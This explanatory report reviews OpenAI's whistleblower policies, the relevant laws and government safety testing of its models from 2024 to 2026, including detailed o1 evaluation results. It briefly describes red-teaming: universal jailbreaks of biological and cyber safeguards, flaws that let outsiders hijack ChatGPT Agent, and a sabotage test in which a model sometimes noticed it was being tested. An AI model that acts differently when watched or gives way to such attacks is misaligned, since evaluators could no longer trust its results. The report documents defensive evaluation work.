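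OpenAI has done more to meet the demand for open criticism. It dropped its ban on disparagement and tells staff that it values internal disagreement. It rejected the demand to protect people who publish confidential information after other routes have failed, as most companies would have done. That leaves the final decision with OpenAI or a government agency, so an employee who has tried both without success has to keep quiet about the details or risk dismissal.

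AIWI had sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations on the 2024 policy and found that the revision addressed eight of them at least in part. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision. AIWI considers the revised policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies, but found no route of appeal and no published figures on how staff use the system. Its most important criticism is that employees may be unable to enforce the policy in court. US technology companies normally hire staff *at will*, meaning they can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, and a promise in an internal policy does not necessarily change that.

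### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* of 22 August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had both resigned from OpenAI, urged Governor Gavin Newsom and California's legislative leaders to pass SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI. The bill would have protected employees who told the state attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they were "disappointed but not surprised" that OpenAI was lobbying against it. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but they replied that the existing federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers. They also argued that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required.

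Saunders and Kokotajlo had both signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked more of companies than SB 1047 did, yet they praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials, which kept companies' legitimate secrets safe. According to Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, this limit also weakens the argument, used by OpenAI, Anthropic and others when lobbying against whistleblower provisions, that such provisions could expose trade secrets.

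Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that took effect in January 2026. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, an AI developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting certain dangers, or use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk.

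Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight or expert-level help with a biological weapon. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have explicit protection when they warn of such risks.

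Anyone on the team that noticed OpenAI's agents using a message board in May 2026 could have raised it under the company's policy, which covers emerging risks from new abilities. But to claim protection under SB 53, they would have needed grounds to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which would have been hard to show from some odd messages. SB 53 also protects employees who report breaches of the law itself, which may be more useful. The law requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee can report that OpenAI is breaking its own.

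OpenAI's policy covers far more concerns than California's SB 53 does, but an employee has a better chance of enforcing the law. Someone who sues successfully under SB 53 can recover attorney's fees (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to people who use it, and remind covered staff of their rights each year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), companies must also give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of disclosures and responses.

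As AIWI pointed out, OpenAI's 2026 policy does not include the monthly updates, the yearly notice or the quarterly summaries. OpenAI may still provide them all. If it does, its directors now regularly receive much of the information about internal reports that Warren and Trahan requested in 2024, although the public does not.

### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists Brian Schatz, who had led the 2024 letter to OpenAI, among the sponsors. The bill would apply the "substantial and specific danger" test to AI workers in private companies, with no minimum number of casualties. Staff could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.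 The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep such disputes out of court.

In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it the day Grassley introduced it. That month he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and her co-authors considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. One of the three, Karl Koch, helps lead AIWI, so they are not neutral, but nobody seriously disputes their central point that federal law still leaves most AI safety warnings unprotected.

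### The dismissals of 2026

Two disputes have tested OpenAI's promise not to retaliate. In one, the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, the month of the revised policy, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male employee, not because of her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, which is itself a warning to other staff.

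OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, noted that OpenAI had not named the outside group they had allegedly shared information with. She cited a Bloomberg report that some of the material concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

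NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) collected the researchers' own accounts from X. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and said that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Korbak said the company told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. She added that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

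OpenAI replied that each of them had broken its rules more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has published no findings, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. But even if Korbak's account is true, his dismissal might not breach the Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI defines retaliation as punishing someone for using their rights under the policy. Those rights cover reports inside the company and to public authorities, but METR is a private organisation. Korbak had to talk to METR as the technical contact for its investigation, but the policy did not protect him if OpenAI later decided that he had said too much.

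Whistleblower law would probably not help him either. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, said that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but that he knew of no law covering disclosures to outside safety groups. He said such disclosures probably should not be protected, and took no position on whether the dismissals were justified. This lack of protection matters more now that AI companies are inviting in outside evaluators, because employees who work with them have to judge in each conversation how much they may say.

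The three fired researchers addressed their open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The policy lets Compliance send concerns to two of these bodies but gives employees no stated right to appeal to any of them. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers. It did not reverse the dismissals.

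*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists. Altman was free to ignore the request, as he had been with the five senators' request in 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power. He had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the start of October, but it concerned the company's cybersecurity incidents, not its treatment of staff.

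## The agreement with the US AI Safety Institute and the first test

OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) early access to its next model, which the institute had no power to demand. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the institute at a summit in Britain in 2023, and NIST, part of the Commerce Department, formally established it early the next year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Congress gave it $10 million in initial funding for fiscal year 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) had about £50 million a year.

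That British figure comes from Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. On 31 July 2024, the day OpenAI replied to the senators, he interviewed US AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Kelly told him "we're not a regulatory organization". The institute would test models, write guidance and do research. She expected pre-release testing to start that year, because the leading developers had agreed to it in their voluntary commitments to the White House and the G7. If a company changed its mind, the institute could not require it to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

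Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, did have some legal power over AI developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, about ten times as many as most models then on the market. But the bureau had not finished the rules, and as Kelly described them, companies would have to report only such a model's existence and the results of their own safety tests, and would not have to let the government run tests.

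Congress could have given the institute a firmer legal basis. On 29 July, two days before OpenAI's reply, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and other groups sent senators a letter with 50 signatories, asking them to establish the institute in law. OpenAI endorsed a bill to do so, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in the same week, as CDO Magazine's *OpenAI to Collaborate with US AI Safety Institute for Safety Testing* (2024) reported. This was a real concession, but it committed OpenAI to little, because the bill would not have created a regulator. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary described the institute's mission as helping companies and agencies to develop voluntary standards. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill that year, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). The institute continued to rest on an executive order, which a later president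 could cancel.

### From Altman's post to the memorandum

Kwon had told the senators, in answer to question 9, that an agreement with US AISI was on the way. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI "would provide early access to our next foundation model", as quoted in *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing*.

OpenAI had made a similar pledge in 2023, when it joined other companies in promising to share models with the British government. The senators evidently had this in mind, because their footnote to question 9, in the copy of the letter on the US Senate website, links to a Politico article about AI testing and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. According to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the British pledge by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after their launch, but it was unclear whether it had ever let UK AISI test one beforehand.

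On 29 August, four weeks after Altman's post, US AISI announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement on how two parties will cooperate. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* lists three things that the agreements were meant to bring about:

- The institute would receive access to "major new models" from each company both before and after their public release.
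- The institute and the companies would do joint research on how to evaluate models' abilities and risks, and on how to reduce the risks.
- The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with UK AISI.

The agreement was broader than Altman's promise, which covered a single model and did not mention access after release. Such access is useful because people often discover what a model can do only once it is widely used.

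The memorandum did not bind OpenAI in law, as Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out. Haven noted three weeks later that the full text was not public, and that NIST had mentioned no means of enforcement and no consequences for a company that disregarded the results. NIST's announcement also left out most of the practical terms:

- how long before a release the institute would get the model
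- which models counted as "major"
- whether the testers would get the final version, and whether its safeguards would be switched on
- what OpenAI would do if the tests turned up something dangerous
- whether the institute could publish its findings without the company's consent

Some of this vagueness is defensible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told Politico in April that testing before release was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". The institute was new, and neither side could know how long a good test would take. The lack of a notice period is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in a single week that spring, and the agreement as announced would have allowed it to give the government no more time than that.

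Altman welcomed the agreement in a post on X, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Jackson read this as a dig at SB 1047, which California's legislature passed the same week. Unlike the memorandum, which OpenAI could have ignored without penalty, the bill would have penalized companies that broke its rules.

In a national security memorandum in October 2024, Biden told the institute to pursue "voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models within 180 days, according to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2024). Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum* adds that the order was "subject to private sector cooperation". The memorandum did not order companies to provide their models.

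### Which model was the next one

Neither Altman nor Kwon named the "next foundation model". The obvious candidate at the time was the successor to GPT-4. OpenAI had announced in May that it was training one, as Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, but it did not come out until 2025. OpenAI first released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, six weeks after Altman's post. It was the first of a new series of models that work through a problem at length before answering. The finished version, o1, followed on 5 December.

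OpenAI (2024) described o1-preview as "a new level of AI capability" and restarted its numbering at 1 to mark the change. The company also called o1-preview an early model that lacked features such as web browsing, said GPT-4o would be better for many common uses, and planned to keep releasing GPT models alongside the new series. A strict reader could therefore argue that o1 was outside OpenAI's main line of models and that the promise applied to the next GPT.

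The broader reading, which counts o1 as the next foundation model, is better. The senators wanted to know whether the government would see OpenAI's next big advance before the public did, and in the autumn of 2024 that advance was o1. OpenAI did not try to withhold o1 on the grounds that it was not a GPT model, which critics would rightly have called an evasion. The memorandum also made the question less important, since "major new models" covers both series.

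### What the institutes saw of o1-preview

When it launched o1-preview, OpenAI said it had recently formalised agreements with both institutes and given them early access to "a research version of this model". It called this a first step that would help establish a process for testing future models.

The public knows little else about the institutes' access. OpenAI did not say when the institutes received the model, how the research version differed from the released one, or what they did with it. The company published a system card, which describes a model's safety tests, on launch day. Its section on outside testing presented findings from Apollo Research and METR but none from either institute (OpenAI, 2024).

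According to the same document, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and the model itself on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September, three days before the release. It had two weeks, with only six days on o1-preview itself. METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do, partly because small changes to its set-up had improved their performance a good deal. The institutes may have had more or less time than METR, but they had at most two weeks if they got the model only after the announcement of 29 August.

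UK AISI evidently tested o1-preview at some point, because it mentions in the later report on o1 that o1-preview could warn users when a hacking technique might trigger a network's alarms and advise them on how to avoid setting them off. It does not say whether it learned this before o1-preview's release.

| | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 12 September 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| What the institutes received | A "research version" | A version without all its safeguards and with faults in using tools |
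| Length of access before release | Not disclosed | "A limited period" |
| Results that OpenAI received before release | Not disclosed | The institutes' initial findings |
| Results that the public received | None from the early access | A technical report and a summary, 13 days after release |

For o1-preview, then, OpenAI kept the literal promise of early access, but there is no public evidence that the access produced a useful evaluation.

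### How the institutes tested o1

The test of o1 was far more substantial. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a technical report of more than 30 pages on it. The tests covered cyberattack, biology, and the development of software and AI. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and findings. US AISI also had help that few private testers could have obtained. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

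To have a comparison for o1's scores, the institutes gave the same tasks to four models that were already public: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the June and October versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If o1 did no better than these, its release would add little to what criminals could already use. o1 could still be dangerous, since the older models might be too.

For most tasks, the institutes ran each model as an agent. Their software sent the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a command, such as running Python code. The software carried out the command inside an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This loop continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

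The testers first tried this set-up on practice tasks, checked the results for faults unrelated to the model's ability, and adjusted the instructions and tools. They then ran the full set, found more faults, fixed what they could, and ran it again. These fixes matter because a badly designed agent can make a model appear less capable than it is.

### The cyber results

US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions. Each challenge requires breaking into a system or cracking a code to find a hidden piece of text. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score was the share of challenges that a model solved at least once. This measure suits cyberattacks because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again.

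On this measure o1 solved 45 percent of the challenges (18 of 40), against 35 percent (14 of 40) for the best of the other models. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the averages alone do not show that o1 was better. Comparing results on individual challenges is more informative. o1 solved every challenge that any of the other four models solved, plus three that none of them did, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts, and the last in only one, so one of its four extra successes over the best rival may have been luck.

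None of the five models solved any of the sixteen challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, according to times recorded by the organisers.

UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Experts graded the challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. At the lowest level, which corresponds to a technical person without security training, o1 solved 79 percent of the challenges and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90 percent. The published figures conflict for the next level, which corresponds to an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience.

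The technical report's cyber chapter opens by giving o1 a success rate of 46 percent at apprentice level, equal to the best of the other models. The detailed results and NIST's web summary give 36 percent for o1 and 46 percent for the best other model, so the opening figure for o1 is probably a mistake. The 36 percent also looks slightly wrong, because there were 13 apprentice challenges and a simple count of successes would give 31, 38 or 46 percent. The report gives exactly 36 percent for apprentice tasks in finding vulnerabilities, so UK AISI may have used that figure as the overall one. The gap between 36 and 46 percent is about one challenge in 13, and UK AISI itself judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best existing models on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

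### Biology and software

For biology, US AISI used five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory knowledge that PhD-level scientists had also taken. Without extra tools, o1 scored below the scientists on everything except reading data from tables. When US AISI gave it software for analysing DNA, it came close to them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. On 33 questions about cloning, the assembly of new DNA molecules, it matched them if the testers took its most frequent answer from 20 tries. UK AISI also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings.

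That last result is the most worrying in the biology chapter, but it comes from only 33 multiple-choice questions. To check how much the multiple-choice format had helped, US AISI rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the models had to supply the answers themselves. Most scores fell, although many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. The institute said it remained uncertain what the results meant for real-world risk, and that a better test would give people the model's help in a laboratory. In its web summary, NIST reported that o1 was about as good as the best earlier models and improved with tools, but left out the comparison with human experts.

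To test AI development skills, US AISI gave the models nine tasks in which they had to improve a machine-learning system or make it run faster. A score of 0 percent meant no improvement, and 100 percent meant matching the best human result. o1 averaged 48 percent, and the best of the other models averaged 49 percent. UK AISI used its own tasks, some of which take a human expert several hours.

| Test | Measure | o1 | Best other model |
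|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI, 40 cyber challenges | Solved in at least one of ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| US AISI, 40 cyber challenges | Average single attempt | 35% | 30% |
| UK AISI, cyber, non-expert level | Solved in at least one of ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI, cyber, apprentice level | Solved in at least one of ten attempts | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI, improving machine-learning systems | Average single attempt | 48% | 49% |
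| US AISI, improving machine-learning systems | Best of ten attempts | 81% | 78% |
| UK AISI, software engineering | Average single attempt | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI, general reasoning | Average single attempt | 57% | 58% |

NIST's headline figures mix two measures. Its cyber figure is based on ten attempts and puts o1 ten points ahead, while its machine learning figure is based on the average attempt and puts o1 one point behind. Using single attempts for both would cut o1's cyber lead to about five points, and using ten attempts for both would put it slightly ahead in machine learning. Either measure supports NIST's overall finding that o1 performed about as well as models already on the market, except in cryptography.

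### The limits of the test

The version of o1 that the institutes received often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers. The institutes changed the instructions and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many tests.

The institutes' own figures suggest that this was a serious problem. In one set of UK AISI tasks, the model had to notice when a tool was faulty and give the right answer anyway. o1 succeeded in 24 percent of attempts, while o1-preview, its less advanced predecessor, succeeded in 73 percent. o1 also did worse than o1-preview at building a simple web service and at finding the mistakes in other agents' work. A company would not normally release a finished model that did so much worse than its preview on these tasks, so the institutes were probably testing an unfinished one. If so,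 the scores are weaker evidence than they appear that o1 was no great advance.

The version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned to add before release. This was an advantage for measuring the model's abilities, since refusals of dangerous requests can mask them. But it meant the published results did not show whether those safeguards worked.

The institutes also had "a limited period of access" and tried only simple agent designs. They spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, although a determined attacker could spend more. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. It had only two challenges at expert level, none at the level of a hostile state, and none on tricking people into giving up access.

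The institutes also cautioned against reading their results as showing whether o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". This was proper, since they had no authority over releases and had run only a partial set of tests, but it left OpenAI alone to decide what the findings implied.

### What the first delivery fulfilled

OpenAI kept the promise Altman made on 1 August. It gave US AISI early access to the next two models it released, and the second time the government had enough access to produce a serious evaluation. OpenAI also went beyond what Altman had described by including the British institute. By December, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* listed both institutes as part of the company's normal testing process.

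For o1, the senators got a good part of the testing they had asked for. Experts from several agencies took part, and OpenAI received the initial findings before the launch. It is unknown whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. When it released o1, OpenAI (2024) mentioned the institutes' tests in a single sentence of the system card and said the card did not include them. Customers could use the model for almost two weeks before they could read the government's findings.

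The main weakness of the arrangement was that the institutes could not stop OpenAI from launching a model, and the o1 results did not put this to the test. Because o1 looked much like its competitors, the institutes had no alarming finding to report, and OpenAI never had to choose between a launch date and a government warning. The institutes' access also depended on both sides wanting it to continue. The US institute became CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated the agreement.

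## Government testing of OpenAI's models since 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had created the US AI Safety Institute, but the institute continued. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a few months after Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both had removed the word "safety", as CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* pointed out. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected CAISI to turn from making AI safe to speeding it up.

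CAISI kept testing models, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The government's tests of o1 in 2024 had already focused on cyberattacks and biology, so this narrower purpose weakened OpenAI's promise of early access less than the new name suggests.

Trump also directed CAISI to help American AI developers protect themselves against hackers and other security threats, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). CAISI now advises the companies it tests, which probably gets it closer access but also gives both sides a reason to keep findings private.

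### The tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The best-documented American tests after o1 took place in the summer of 2025. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and a computer for a user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had given CAISI and UK AISI early access to prototypes so that they could try to get past its safeguards against biological misuse. The testers were finding out how hard it was to get answers to queries that OpenAI had supplied.

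The testers worked in four rounds, and OpenAI repaired its safeguards between rounds. They found seven "universal" attacks, which work on many forbidden requests with little adjustment. OpenAI said it had patched all seven. It praised UK AISI in particular and did not say how many of the seven, if any, CAISI had found.

The British institute continued its work with GPT-5, which came out in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a collaboration that began in May, with roughly weekly meetings. UK AISI received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, UK AISI thought that the safeguards were much stronger and that anyone looking for a universal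 attack would probably trigger enough warnings to lose their account. OpenAI published this judgement, but UK AISI's own *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

CAISI's main contribution was its July search for ways an outsider could take control of ChatGPT Agent while it worked for someone else. Its staff found two previously unknown flaws. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

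This is the clearest known case of an American government test making an OpenAI product safer, but it wasn't really a pre-release test. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the version customers already had. OpenAI argued that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before each launch. The flaws support that argument, and the 2024 memorandum had provided for access after release. The argument is also convenient for a company, because a test after launch cannot delay the launch.

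The public learned much less from these tests than from those of o1, for which the two governments published a full technical report. This time NIST published a three-paragraph notice that referred readers to the companies' blog posts, and UK AISI did much the same. There are good reasons to withhold the details of security flaws, but they don't explain why the governments published no summary.

CAISI publishes evaluations of other companies' models. NIST's news list includes an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI doesn't need a company's permission to test them or report the results. As a result, the public can read CAISI's findings on DeepSeek more easily than its findings on OpenAI.

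### The renegotiated agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. OpenAI had mentioned a newly signed, updated agreement with CAISI in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, so the government may have announced the change long after making it.

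The government did not disclose the terms, but NIST's description of the agreements can be set beside its description of 2024:

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Major new models", before and after release | Models before and after release, including some that remain unreleased |
| Safeguards during tests | Not mentioned | Developers frequently reduce or remove them |
| Who takes part | The institute, working closely with UK AISI | Evaluators from across government, through a taskforce called TRAINS |
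| Setting | Not mentioned | Classified environments allowed |
| Purpose | Research on evaluation, and suggested safety improvements | Voluntary product improvements, and knowledge of AI abilities and international competition |

Most of these changes make the tests more serious. Staff with security clearances can use secret information about weapons or hacking that they could not give a private tester, and testing a model without safeguards reveals more of what it can do. However, less of the work can become public. The new agreements are still voluntary, and NIST again mentioned no minimum notice before a launch and no consequence for ignoring a result.

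NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if the count began with the memoranda of August 2024. The total covers several companies and includes tests done before and after release. NIST did not list the models, so the total doesn't show whether OpenAI had submitted every major model.

The institution was not very stable. Axios reported that Chris Fall had only recently become director, after his predecessor, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job within four days.

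### The record, release by release

The table draws on the system cards that OpenAI normally publishes with each major model and on the government's announcements. "Not documented" means that neither NIST's announcements nor OpenAI's accounts of its work with CAISI describe such a test, though one may have taken place.

| Release | US government testing before release | What the government tested | Results made public |
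|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| o3, April 2025 | Not documented | Biological safeguards, apparently after release | Not documented separately |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Yes | Biological safeguards, then product security, mainly after release | OpenAI's summary |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes, according to its system card | Cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and safeguards | No CAISI scores |
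| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, late 2025 to spring 2026 | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Yes, a review that ended in clearance by CAISI | Not documented | None from CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

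CAISI has done 40 evaluations, so it probably tested some of the OpenAI models that have no public record of a test. But OpenAI's 2024 promise was about particular models, and for most of its releases since then, outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI kept it.

OpenAI disclosed more about British testing of GPT-5.6. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports UK AISI's findings on Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in seven out of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. UK AISI also tested whether Sol would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases of unprompted sabotage, but it cautioned that the model sometimes noticed it was being tested.

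UK AISI's findings on safeguards were worse. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks that produced prohibited help with cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI said it had worked to fix those reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway. It can reasonably reply that it has other defences, such as banning accounts, and that it published an unflattering result. No comparable American finding on any OpenAI model has appeared since the o1 report.

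The gap matters most for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyberattack, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The outside evaluators in the biology and cybersecurity sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are SecureBio and Irregular, both private organisations. The American government very likely examined Astra as well, since Axios reported in July that Altman was about to show OpenAI's most powerful model to the White House.

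### The June order and the limited release of GPT-5.6

In 2024 OpenAI decided how much access to offer the government, but in June 2026 the government began to influence when the company could launch models.

Concern about hacking drove the change. In April, Anthropic had announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its third section required the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, then design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Companies could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before a wider release. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days, according to a commentator quoted in *Trump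 signs executive order for AI testing*.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. OpenAI took a similar position a day after Trump signed it, proposing that CAISI assess the most capable models before release but have no power to approve or block them.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad, to require Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the directive but took both models offline. They returned on 1 July.

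Altman discussed the upcoming launch of GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and told employees that a limited launch was "not our preferred long term model". On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for this after a preview of the company's plans and the models' abilities. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reported that the group consisted of about 20 organisations vetted by the government, while OpenAI said more mildly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

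On 8 July OpenAI confirmed that CAISI had cleared a broader release, which followed the next day. The restriction had lasted thirteen days. When it began, OpenAI said it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

OpenAI did more in 2026 than it had promised in 2024, when it offered the government early access to its models but did not commit to waiting for an answer before a release. In August 2024, Warren and Trahan had asked Altman whether US AISI could delay or stop a release. Two years later the government did delay one, although its testers had no written authority to do so.

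### Whether this amounts to licensing

Many commentators concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The national security law publication Lawfare took this view in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), as did Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's steps together created a licence, though no single one did. The government set the standard, decided who got early access, and gave permission for a general launch. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion on the day of the limited release.

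OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, and it has a good legal argument. The order does not require a licence to act, and Just Security argues that a president could not have required one without a statute because the courts would quickly stop it. A source also told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the action against Anthropic, which is some evidence that the company was not simply frightened into cooperating.

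The disagreement over the word "voluntary" depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The Commerce Department had just used export controls to force a competitor's products off the market, so OpenAI could call its agreement voluntary and still know that refusing might have consequences. The word is accurate for the order but misleading about the choices OpenAI had that week.

The arrangement may fall short even of an ordinary licensing system, which has published criteria, a deadline and some way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the action against Anthropic rested on no agreed threshold and came after customers were already using the models. The Center for American Progress reported that the administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information wrote that officials were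 still refusing to release information about it.

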